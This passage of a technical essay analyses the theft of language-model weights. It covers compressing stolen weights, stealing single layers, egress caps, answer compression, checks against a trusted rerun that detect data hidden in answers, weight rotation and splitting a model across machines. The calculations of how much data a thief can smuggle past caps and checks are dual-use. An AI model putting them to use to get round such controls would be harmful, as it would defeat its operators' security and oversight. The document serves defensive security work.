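| Qwen2-7B, original | 100% | 70.5 | 100% | 2.55 | 100% |
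| 3.01 bits | 18.8% | 65.5 | 88% | 2.81 | 92% |
| 2.26 bits | 14.1% | 61.2 | 78% | 3.16 | 82% |
| 1.5 bits | 9.4% | 48.5 | 49% | 3.22 | 81% |
| Random weights | none | 27.4 | 0% | 6.0 | 0% |

The random models of both sizes scored about as well as guessing, so the copies' exam scores must come mostly from the compressed weights.

The "low compression" row in Brown and colleagues' table is easy to misread because it describes the smallest copy. "Low" evidently refers to the number of bits, since their text gives that row's score, 48.5, for Qwen2-7B at 1.52 bits. They describe the 1.15-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B as 16 times smaller than the original, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

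In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, the 2024 workshop version of their paper, Brown and Mazeika claimed compression of up to 16 times with minimal trade-offs. The abstract of the later paper raises this to between 16 and 100 times. A model 100 times smaller would have 0.16 bits per parameter, and Brown and colleagues report no exam score for any copy that small. The smallest copy they tested on MMLU, at 0.58 bits per parameter, is about 28 times smaller than the original and scored 8 points lower.

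### The comparison at equal size

Compressed to 0.58 bits per parameter, all 28 layers of Qwen2-1.5B take up about 95 megabytes, while one exact layer takes up 94. The compressed copy recovers about 74% of the gap on MMLU. A copy at 1.15 bits per parameter would take up about as much space as two exact layers and recover about 95% of the gap. Brown and colleagues don't make this comparison.

There appears to be no matching figure for one exact layer, but it would probably be near zero on this training budget. Even with 13 exact layers, Sanyal and colleagues' half-model beat guessing on PIQA by only about a quarter as much as the original model did.

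Most of the bits in an exact layer also add precision that hardly affects the score. In Qwen2-1.5B, going from 0.58 to 1.15 bits per weight added 6.5 points on MMLU, while going from 2.03 to 16 bits added only one. At 2.03 bits per weight, a thief could fit eight layers into the space of one exact layer, but 20 of the model's 28 layers would still be missing. In a compressed copy of the whole model, every layer receives an input that resembles the one it was trained on, so the repair training has to correct errors rather than teach whole layers.

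The size of the compressed copy is less certain because Brown and colleagues describe compressing each layer's weights but don't say whether they also compressed the embedding or counted it in the bits per parameter. If they compressed it to the same degree, the whole copy takes up about 112 megabytes, still close to the size of one layer. If they left it at 16 bits, it adds 467 megabytes, and the copy is as large as six exact layers. Even six exact layers would probably not be enough on such a small budget. Huang and colleagues' attacker had the first six of 32 layers and gained nothing measurable, though noise in the model's answers may be part of the reason.

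The rough copy also takes little training to repair, because a billion tokens is only about 0.014% of the original training data. It could therefore meet Brown and colleagues' condition for a successful theft with γ as low as 0.02%, if the compression itself took little computing.

### When the thief already has a public model

The rough copy has less of an advantage if the thief already has a good public model. Suppose again that Qwen2-1.5B were secret and Qwen2-0.5B, which scores 45.4 on MMLU, were public. The 0.58-bit copy would score only 3 points higher than the public model, closing 27% of the gap between the two originals. The 1.15-bit copy would still close 86% of the gap. If Qwen2-7B were secret and Qwen2-1.5B public, the 1.5-bit copy of the secret model would score 8 points below the public one and be useless as it stood.

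An exact layer placed in Qwen2-0.5B would have to improve that model by 3 points to match the 0.58-bit copy. No stitching experiment with language models showed a gain, even when the larger model supplied many layers.

An exact layer is more likely to be more useful than a rough copy of the whole model when the secret model is a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one. The errors from heavy compression could be much larger than the small changes the thief wants, while an exact layer would preserve the changes made to that layer. A thief might avoid the problem by compressing only the differences from the public model, but Brown and colleagues tested neither option.

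### How far one exam can be trusted

In Brown and colleagues' results, the point where damage begins depends on whether it is measured by MMLU score or by loss. At 1.15 bits, Qwen2-1.5B scored only 0.6 points lower on MMLU than at 2.03 bits, but its loss was 0.36 higher. At 1.5 bits, Qwen2-7B scored 12.7 points lower than at 2.26 bits, but its loss was only 0.06 higher. They report no tests of mathematics, programming or long answers. Heavily compressed models may keep their MMLU scores while getting worse at mathematics, as Gromov and colleagues' shortened models did.

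The comparison between the two model sizes also puts the larger one at a disadvantage, because it received a twentieth as much repair training. That alone may explain why it recovered less, and more training might raise its 1.5-bit copy well above 48.5.

Brown and colleagues compare their method with AQLM, which compresses models that have to run in compressed form. At 0.58 bits, the AQLM copy of Qwen2-1.5B had a loss of 8.49, worse than a model trained from random weights on a billion tokens. The AQLM copy therefore probably wasn't retrained as theirs was. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better compression from the benefit of retraining. With Qwen2-7B, AQLM did about as well as their method at 2.26 and 3.01 bits.

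### Newer methods below one bit

Several research groups have since compressed models to less than one bit per weight, mostly to run them on cheap hardware. Chong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *NanoQuant*, replace each weight matrix with scaling factors and the product of two narrower matrices that contain only +1 and −1. If these matrices are narrow enough, their entries use less than one bit for each weight they replace. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShamAN-Q*, keep this format but choose the entries with a better estimate of which errors do the most harm. Both methods tune the model on a small amount of text before storing it, and neither unpacks and retrains it afterwards. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

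| Model | Method | Uncompressed | About 1 bit | About 0.8 bits | About 0.55 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mei and colleagues | 9.39 | 16.72 | 18.84 | 25.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mei and colleagues | 7.00 | 11.82 | 14.77 | 18.21 |
| Llama-2-70B | Chong and colleagues | 3.32 | 6.52 | 7.61 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chong and colleagues | 6.24 | 14.97 | 18.16 | 25.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | Chong and colleagues | 2.86 | 11.32 | 13.75 | 19.69 |

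These results partly support those of Brown and colleagues. For Qwen3-1.7B at about 0.55 bits, the increase in perplexity is equivalent to a 1.00 increase in loss. After a billion tokens of repair, the loss of Brown and colleagues' 0.58-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B was still 0.99 above the original's. The models and texts differ, and Mei and colleagues tuned their copies on text from the same collection they tested on, which makes their results look better. Still, their method preserved a broadly similar amount at this size without the repair step, so combining the two approaches might work better than either alone.

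The practical scores are much less encouraging for a thief. The 0.55-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 38.4% on a set of reasoning tests. If these are the six tests that Chong and colleagues used, guessing would give about 37.5%. Even at one bit, their copy of Qwen3-8B scored 48.9% against the original's 71.2%, so it kept about a third of the original's lead over guessing. Their 0.55-bit copy of Llama-3-70B predicted text worse than an uncompressed Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights (perplexity 9.74), which needs a smaller file. Without repair, such a copy may be worth less than a small public model.

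Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BTC-LLM*, report a much smaller loss with a method closer to that of Brown and colleagues, in which groups of +1 and −1 share a table. At 0.8 bits per weight, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B fell by 3.1%. In their 2025 preprint, they also applied the table to a 1.3-billion-parameter model that already used one bit per weight. At 0.8 bits, its accuracy stayed at about 43% while its perplexity rose from 14.4 to 18.2, and at 0.5 bits its accuracy was 39.6%. These drops in accuracy are small, but one-bit weights had already weakened the model.

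*LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) went down to 0.1 bits per weight by training the model in its compressed form. A thief using this method would have to do the training before the transfer, on the victim's machines, where it might attract attention. Chong and colleagues put the time needed to compress Llama-2-7B to about one bit per weight on a data-centre graphics card at 124 hours with LittleBit and 1.7 hours with their own method.

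The size of the compressed file also shows why the embedding matters. At 0.1 bits per weight, a model should shrink by a factor of 160, but Lee and colleagues report a factor of about 31 for Llama2-13B. This is probably because the embedding and output layer stayed at 16 bits, which makes them about 0.66 GB of the 0.9 GB file.

Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, offer a reason why quality drops when a model is stored at less than one bit per weight. They found that the signs of trained weights look like coin flips and are mostly left over from the random starting weights. Storing them exactly takes one bit per weight. By a standard result in information theory, a copy that used all of its 0.58 bits per weight on the signs would still get at least 8% of them wrong. The repair training therefore has to make up for errors that no compression method could avoid at that size.

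### Whether larger models compress better

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, which would make the most valuable models the most exposed. Their most striking example is Llama-3-70B compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter. For that copy, they measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low. They didn't run the copy on any test.

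A low error of this kind can be misleading, because large models often have small weights. Replacing every weight with zero would give an error equal to the average squared weight, which may itself be tiny. For independent weights that follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest possible error at R bits per weight is

error ÷ average squared weight = 2^(−2R).

This gives 25% at 1 bit, 45% at 0.58 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights are not fully independent, so a good method can do somewhat better. At one bit, Mei and colleagues report errors of 40% to 50% of the weights' overall size, or 16% to 25% when squared, which is close to the theoretical limit. Unless Llama-3-70B's weights are far more regular than those of other models, a 0.1-bit copy would preserve very little of them.

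Tests of running models give mixed evidence on whether larger models tolerate more compression. In Llama 2, *BitShare* (2026) found that perplexity doubled at 2.02 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model but only at 1.61 bits for the 70-billion one, as Brown and colleagues would expect. In Llama 3, it doubled with less compression in the larger model, at 2.91 bits against 2.30 for the 8-billion one. The larger model then deteriorated more slowly, reaching ten times its original perplexity at 1.41 bits, against 1.68 for the smaller one. Chong and colleagues' one-bit compression also did more damage to the larger Llama 3 model, multiplying its perplexity by 4, compared with 2.4 for the smaller one. None of these tests included Brown and colleagues' repair step, so how well a very large model recovers from compression below one bit remains unmeasured.

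## Limiting how much data leaves the server

A thief who has broken into a server still has to get the weights out, whether as one exact layer or as a compressed copy of the whole model. An egress limit, or upload limit, caps the outgoing data even if the thief controls every computer behind the connection. This defence suits language models because their weights are very large compared with the text they produce. It loses much of that advantage when the thief takes a single layer, which is a few per cent of the model's size or less.

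### The original proposal

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, described the idea in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). If all the text a model ever sends to users takes up less space than its weights, the operator can cap total uploads below the model's size, so that the full uncompressed weights could never leave over the network.

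The scheme depends first on how much the model is used. Greenblatt argued that a developer's most capable model would probably generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a developer expecting heavier use would have reason to train a better model. He warned that the scheme would work less well for cheaper models, which developers build to answer huge numbers of requests.

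The operator also has to send out as little data as possible. Prompts don't count towards the cap because they come from outside, and rejected drafts and hidden reasoning can stay in the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an adjoining facility with its own cap. Greenblatt also suggests compressing the answers before they leave.

Finally, the cap must be hard to get around. He imagined a building with a single entrance, where departing staff are searched and the outgoing cables have several independent meters and can physically carry only a limited amount of data.

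He considered a then-hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes (TB) of weights. If it wrote a short book for every person on Earth, it would generate about 800 trillion tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, these would compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. Ten layers would still fit in that space if the model had 100 of equal size. In a small experiment with Pythia models, his colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked out of reach without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the compressed books would take up as much space as the model.

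Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could, relatively cheaply, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that serious work on compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These are personal guesses. He noted that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

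He also listed ways round the cap. Intruders could use the model without removing it, which he considered less harmful than losing the weights but still serious. They could compress the weights, and experiments by Brown and colleagues have since shown that weights can be compressed much more than usual. They could train a smaller imitation inside the data centre, though he thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for some time. Physical theft would still be possible too. He did not list stealing only part of a model.

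### How long removal takes

Brown and colleagues estimate the time a thief needs with a simple formula:

days = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (data per user per day × accounts × usable share)

The compression ratio is 1 for uncompressed weights and 1/32 for a copy 32 times smaller. The accounts are those the thief controls. The usable share is the fraction of outgoing data that the thief can use to hide stolen data in ordinary answers.

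Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, which they chose to resemble GPT-4. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million users, and can use a tenth of what they receive. That allows the thief to remove about 600 megabytes a day:

2.88 × 10¹³ ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days

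The table applies these values to three targets. Brown and colleagues don't consider a single layer, so the last row assumes the model consists of 100 equal layers. The chance of going unnoticed is 0.999 to the power of the number of days, based on their figure of a 0.1% risk of detection per day.

| What the thief removes | Size | Days needed | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 0.2% |
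| Whole model, compressed to 1/32 | 113 GB | 188 | 83% |
| One exact layer of 100 | 36 GB | 60 | 94% |

Copying the whole model off the server would take an attacker more than 16 years and almost certainly fail. The attacker would probably succeed with either the compressed copy or the single layer. If the daily risk of detection were 1%, the chance of success would fall to 15% for the compressed copy and 55% for the layer.

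Brown and colleagues describe their inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates. They treat the daily risk of detection as fixed, although a more active thief is easier to notice. They also ignore the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which could expose the thief too.

They also count an interrupted theft as a failure, which leaves out the layers stolen before the interruption. If the daily risk of detection is 0.1%, the defender has an even chance of noticing an attempt to steal the whole model within 693 days. By then, the attacker would have copied about 11 of the 100 layers.

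The estimated time to steal the single layer falls sharply if the service sends more than text. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes just over a day. With half an hour of speech as well, it takes about 85 minutes, and with half an hour of video, about two minutes. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that send images, sound and video to users. The limit on data leaving the servers that hold the weights could then be kept low enough for text alone.

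### What the cap itself guarantees

The 6,000 days in this example come mostly from assumptions about the thief, not from the cap. The operator couldn't set the cap below 3 TB a day without compressing answers or turning users away, because the 100 million users together receive that much text. At that rate, a thief who used the entire connection could remove the whole model in 1.2 days and one layer in about 17 minutes. Assuming that the thief controls only 0.2% of the accounts and can use only a tenth of their data makes the theft take 5,000 times as long. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a thief who needs to stay hidden for months, but one who doesn't mind being discovered afterwards has less reason to hold back.

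No workable cap on uploads would stop the theft of one layer. To make the theft take a year for a thief using the whole connection, the operator would have to limit uploads to about 100 megabytes a day, roughly 1/30,000 of what users need. A cap is therefore useful only if a single layer is worth little to the thief. The experiments on small training budgets support that assumption, although none tested a single layer directly.

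The operator should set the cap according to the smallest copy of the whole model that would still be useful after repair:

cap ≤ size of the smallest useful copy ÷ time needed to notice and stop the theft

Suppose a copy at 1/32 of the original size is the smallest useful one and the operator needs a week to respond. The cap would then have to be about 16 GB a day, nearly 190 times less than the uncompressed text. A thief could still extract a single layer in just over two days. If monitoring could reliably limit the thief to a tenth of the connection, the operator could set the cap ten times higher.

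When a developer privately fine-tunes a public model, the secret weights may take up no more space than a single layer. Developers often store fine-tuning as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, considers a team that runs a public model with a private adapter on its own machines. The adapter might take up 10 to 200 megabytes, while the team's normal use sends out about 0.7 GB a day. A thief using all of that capacity would need between 20 minutes and 8 hours to steal the whole adapter, so an egress limit offers little protection here.

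### When a day's output is as large as the model

Greenblatt hoped that a model's lifetime output might be smaller than its weights, but this now looks much less likely for large services. The 2026 post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 TB. At those sizes, an egress limit alone would delay theft of the whole model by about a day. The traffic figure is a rough guess, scaled up from the published volume of another service, OpenRouter.

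One reply is that a large company spreads its traffic over several data centres, each of which can have its own cap. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated the output for Google, which processed about 1 quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth of these were output, at 2 bytes each, Google produced about 7 TB of output a day, or 700 GB for each of ten data centres. Allowing for growth in both traffic and models since then, the commenter settled on 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB of weights, so a day's output would still be about as large as the model. Separate caps also help less if a thief breaks into several data centres and takes a different part of the model from each.

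Another commenter objected that a thief couldn't use the whole connection for a day, because customers would notice if every request failed. On this view, the thief could use only the spare capacity the operator leaves for busy periods, plus whatever an obvious attack could remove before someone stopped it. The post's author agreed that the operator would need a margin, but described the cap as a backstop for when monitoring fails. If the thief could use only 10% of the traffic, stealing the whole model would take ten times as long. To keep the margin small, an operator can allow short bursts of traffic while enforcing a fixed daily total.

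These defenses help protect a complete model more than a single layer. A layer that makes up 1% of the weights would take up only 1% of a day's traffic.

### Compressing the answers

An operator that compresses answers before sending them can lower the cap on outgoing data without turning users away. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the study behind the post, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far answers can be compressed. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in some of the tests.

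The lossless method uses a small language model that the operator can risk losing, with one copy inside the protected area and another outside. The inner copy predicts each token of the answer. If it gave a token probability p, recording that token takes about −log₂ p bits. A token predicted with 90% probability takes about 0.15 bits, and one predicted with 0.1% probability takes about 10. The outer copy makes the same predictions and uses the recorded bits to reconstruct the exact text.

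With Mistral-7B as the small model, real chatbot conversations shrank to 0.18 of their original size. Adapters trained on particular topics reduced this to 0.09, or 0.10 when the system had to choose the adapter from the user's prompt alone, as it might in practice. The ratio ranged from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat. However, the copies of the model that compress and decompress the text must make exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can make the text unreadable.

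If the user doesn't need the original wording, the large model can rewrite its answer more briefly before it is compressed. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this reduced the compression ratio to between 0.034 and 0.039. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the most compressible version barely affected accuracy, but they didn't measure whether the shorter explanations were as clear or as useful for learning.

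In the paper's most extreme method, a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem, asks the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and uses the replies to revise its solution. The server running Opus can work out the questions by running Haiku itself, so only the ten one-bit replies have to leave the server. That is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

When Opus answered its questions, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not on the easier tests, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On the GSM8K maths problems, it corrected 23.3% with Opus's answers and 19.1% without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, it corrected 7.9% and 6.5%. On AIME and one set of algebra problems, Haiku did slightly better alone. Most of the improvement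 therefore came from letting Haiku work on the problems again. In the main tests, Opus was also given the correct answer, which it wouldn't have in normal use.

The table shows how long theft would take at these ratios for a 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily text, if the thief can use the whole connection. The times for the full model are the post's estimates, which its author rounded down. The other columns scale those times to a copy at 1/32 of the original size and to a single layer of a model with 100 equal layers.

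| How answers leave | Whole model | Copy at 1/32 | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Compressed with Mistral-7B | 5 days | 4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Compressed with topic adapters | 10 days | 8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Rewritten, then compressed | 20 days | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 days | 8 days | 2.5 days |

The last row assumes that the questions always work, which they don't, and the post's author says the method isn't ready for production. The compression methods that work today could lengthen the theft of a whole model from one day to a few weeks, which would give an incident team time to act. An attacker could still take a compressed copy or a single layer within a day.

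### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

An operator can also reduce how much stolen data a thief can hide in permitted traffic. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose recording every prompt and answer and having a separate, trusted server check a random sample. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the trusted server should choose nearly the same tokens. If someone has altered an answer to carry stolen data, it will differ from the trusted server's version more than it should.

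The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. When the researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of positions. With Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, only 0.2% branched. The checker must therefore accept any token that an honest rerun might plausibly have produced. If it would accept only one token at a given position, a thief can hide nothing there. If it would accept two, the thief can hide at most one bit:

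hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

Rinberg and colleagues added this up for answers to 500 real user prompts, using four open models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who stayed within the accepted range could use less than 0.5% of the answers' theoretical capacity, so theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example of a 1 TB model with about 1 TB of traffic a day, the minimum time to steal the model rises from one day to more than 200.

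The checker's false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. In honest answers of 500 tokens, the checker would wrongly flag up to five tokens per answer at the first rate, but only about one token in every 20 such answers at the second, which would be far easier for a security team to handle.

In Brown and colleagues' formula, replacing the usable share of 0.1 with 0.005 changes the time for one layer to

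2.88 × 10¹¹ ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.005) = 1,200 days,

or more than three years. At a 0.1% daily risk of detection, the chance of going unnoticed falls from 94% to 30%. The compressed copy would take about ten years, with a 2% chance. The delay grows by a factor of 20 rather than 200 because Brown and colleagues had already assumed that the thief could use only a tenth of the data. The combination is rough, since they measure the share against the size of the text as a file, which is about twice the theoretical capacity that Rinberg and colleagues use. On the latter basis, the layer would take roughly twice as long again.

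The 1,200-day figure also depends on the thief receiving data through only 200,000 accounts. If the thief could collect hidden data from all the traffic in Rinberg and colleagues' example, stealing one layer would take about two days, even if every answer stayed within the accepted range. Checking answers can make stealing a layer slow only if the operator also limits how many accounts one person can control.

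The extra computation looks manageable. The trusted server already has the finished answer, so it can check all the tokens in parallel, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than generating them one by one. It can also check just a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The guarantee holds only if the trusted server is free of intruders, the records are complete, and the thief can't predict which answers the server will check or influence the random seeds. Data must also have no other way out, such as the timing of messages. The measurements come from models with 3 to 30 billion weights and ordinary prompts, so a determined attacker might be able to hide more data.

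Defenders who check answers still need the cap, because checking detects altered answers but doesn't necessarily stop them. A thief who is willing to be caught can ignore the accepted range and send data as fast as the connection allows. The cap then limits how much data leaves before the defender reacts.

### Company practice and security levels

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards for its more capable models. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the limits make the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender, and that Anthropic's systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, even from badly compromised systems, which suggests they weren't yet that low. It also reported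 that the work helped it understand how data leaves its internal systems.

The announcement doesn't specify the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to get a layer or a compressed copy off the server. Anthropic's report on the same safeguards lists the limits among measures against thieves who don't work for a state. Other measures include controls on what software employees' computers can run and a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access.

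The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed a five-level scale for comparing such defences in a 2024 report on securing model weights. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the levels as follows.

| Security level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime groups or insiders |
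| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Anthropic's stated aim of stopping non-state attackers corresponds most closely to level 3 on RAND's scale. Rinberg and colleagues intend their checks to help move a system from level 3 to level 4 and to lay some of the groundwork for level 5. They recommend combining the checks with egress limits, verifying users' identities, and blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer a recorded request. These measures don't protect against a thief who can carry a storage device out of the building, and an attacker at the top of the scale might well have the means to try.

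## Protecting and marking individual layers

An egress limit slows a thief down no matter what the outgoing data contains. Defenders can also change the weights so that stolen pieces don't fit together or can be traced, and choose which machine holds which part of the model.

### Rotating the attention weights

Brown and colleagues examined a defence that periodically changes a model's weights without changing its answers. They credit the idea to a 2023 document by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. In the attention part of each layer, the query matrix W_Q turns each token's list of numbers into a query vector, and the key matrix W_K turns it into a key vector. To decide how much one token draws on another, the model multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The defence relies on the fact that applying the same rotation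 to both vectors doesn't change this score.

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 4), so the score is 6 + 4 = 10. After a quarter turn, the query is (−1, 3), the key is (−4, 2), and the score is 4 + 6 = 10 again. Someone who combined the old query with the new key would get −10. For whole matrices and a rotation R, the same fact reads

(R·W_Q)ᵀ · (R·W_K) = W_Qᵀ · RᵀR · W_K = W_Qᵀ · W_K,

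where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. RᵀR drops out because it turns a vector and then turns it back. The attention scores depend only on the product, so the model behaves as before. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes the same freedom for attention's other two matrices, value and output, with a separate rotation for each attention head.

In this defence, the server picks new rotations at intervals, wipes the graphics card's memory and loads the rotated weights. A query matrix stolen in one interval then doesn't match a key matrix stolen in another, which should frustrate a thief who collects a model in small pieces.

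Brown and colleagues found the defence insufficient on its own. The product of the two matrices stays the same in every interval, so an attacker can still use it to identify the layer and as a fixed reference for relating pieces from different times. They also tried adding irregular noise to the weights. This raised the error in relating the pieces by nearly 50% and lowered the MMLU score by 6%, but they expected a capable attacker to filter out such simple noise.

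Rotation can protect a single layer only if the transfer takes longer than one interval. A layer taken whole within one interval computes the same thing as the unrotated version and would fit into a public base model just as well. In the earlier example, hiding one layer in ordinary answers took 60 days, so hourly rotations would spread the transfer over 1,440 intervals.

Even then, most of the layer would stay the same. The feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and a rotation mixes the numbers, so the two don't combine the way the attention matrices do. In Qwen2-1.5B, the feed-forward part holds 88% of a layer's weights, and pieces of it taken at different times would still fit together.

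Many current models also leave less room for rotation in attention because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which turns pairs of numbers in the query and key by angles that depend on each token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that a general rotation of the kind in the formula above interferes with these turns and changes the model's answers. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that the query and key can only be rotated harmlessly one pair at a time, while RoPE does not restrict the value and output matrices.

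*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the changes a defender can still make, including both rotations and changes of scale. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads, which share two sets of keys, and each head uses 128 numbers. By this count, the defender can freely change only 256 numbers per layer in the query and key matrices, compared with about 197,000 in a basic transformer with 12 heads of the same size.

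Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, use the same rotation to prevent people from averaging a published model's weights with those of a related model, while still letting them run it. The average of a rotated query matrix and an unrotated one is equivalent to neither, so the merged model performs badly. But the rotation wouldn't stop someone from moving a complete layer into a related model, because the layer's own matrices still match each other. The layer-swapping experiments by Bandarkar and colleagues worked about as well without averaging as with it.

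### Splitting the model across machines

Operators who split a large model across several machines can give each machine a set of consecutive whole layers or a slice of every layer. The table compares the two methods for Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, on eight machines. It leaves out the embedding and the output layer.

| | Whole layers | Slices of every layer |
|---|---|---|
| One machine holds | 10 complete layers in a row | One eighth of each of the 80 layers |
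| Stolen weights at 16 bits | 17.6 GB | 17.6 GB |
| Machines needed for one complete layer | 1 | 8 |
| Machines needed for all layers | 8 | 8 |

Slicing protects better against the theft of a complete layer, because no single machine has one. Each slice holds some of the attention heads and some of the feed-forward weights, and the model adds up the contributions of all eight slices before the next step. A thief with only one slice therefore has the wrong inputs from the feed-forward part of the first layer onward. A thief who gets ten consecutive layers, by contrast, keeps nine of the original connections between neighbouring layers, which seem to matter for recovery. None of the experiments described so far measured how useful a slice of every layer would be, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

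Slicing also requires all the machines to exchange data within every layer, so operators often place the slices on graphics cards in the same server, where connections are fastest. A thief who controls that server can reach every slice, so the split offers little protection. Keeping each layer whole on one machine requires much less communication, since each machine only passes results to the next. Long and colleagues chose this arrangement for their volunteer network for that reason.

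Their system also makes it harder to collect the model one machine at a time. Two neighbouring machines agree on a random transformation of the lists of numbers that pass between them. One builds the transformation into the weights that produce the lists, the other builds its reverse into the weights that read them, and both then discard the transformation. Unlike a rotation of queries and keys, this also changes the feed-forward weights, because they read from and write to the same lists.

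To collect every part, a thief in the volunteer network has to keep leaving and rejoining until the network has assigned each part to one of the thief's machines. Suppose that the model has S parts, that the network runs R copies of each, and that the thief controls a fraction p of the machines. Over T intervals, Long and colleagues estimate the chance of having held every part as

without transformations: (p·R·T)^S

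with transformations: (T − 2) · (3·p·R)^S.

Transformations make the thief much less likely to succeed because all the parts must be collected within about three consecutive intervals. In a hypothetical case with eight parts, ten copies of each and a thief who controls 0.1% of the machines, the chance of success after 50 intervals is about 1 in 250 without transformations and about 1 in 30 billion with them. The estimate assumes that the thief can't gain a much larger share of the network, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that protection weakens if many participants are dishonest.

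The method added little overhead in their tests. With a new transformation every 30 seconds, Llama 3.2 1B answered about 3% more slowly and used 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more graphics memory. After 10,000 transformations, its predictions had barely changed, provided the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk to stop rounding errors from accumulating. The method added 1.6% to training time. Long and colleagues simulated all of this on one machine, so delays in a real network could be different.

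The estimate that repairing mismatched parts takes at least 60% as much work as training from scratch may not apply to every thief. The researchers measured it with a mismatch at every boundary between layers, which raised the model's perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. A thief who collects runs of ten layers has far fewer mismatches to repair and might need less work. The estimate also assumes ordinary retraining, and an attack that used quantities the transformations leave unchanged, the weakness Brown and colleagues found in rotation, might take less. Long and colleagues also say that repair would take almost no work if a thief could compare the network's internal results for identical inputs at different times. They argue that the network can easily prevent this.

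The transformations give much less protection against a thief who wants only one layer and takes it all at once. An untrained host can adapt to them, as it can to the unknown coordinates of a recovered output layer. A public base model used as the host would lose its main advantage, because the transformed layer would not fit it immediately. But if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of that base, comparing the two may reveal the transformation, as it did with several other methods of disguising weights.

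### Keeping part of the model in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that can't be read from the rest of the computer, even by the operating system or its administrator. A thief who controls everything else on the machine can't read weights that stay inside it, unless the thief finds a flaw in the hardware or can infer secrets from signals such as timing.

Running a model inside such an environment is slow, because most of them belong to ordinary processors and can't use a graphics processor, which does large matrix multiplications much faster. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times for running a whole model inside. Companies that put a model on customers' own devices have therefore looked for ways to protect only part of it. Some graphics processors have secure areas of their own, but mature support is largely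 confined to recent Nvidia server chips, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The operator of a modern data centre may therefore be able to protect the whole model where a phone maker can't.

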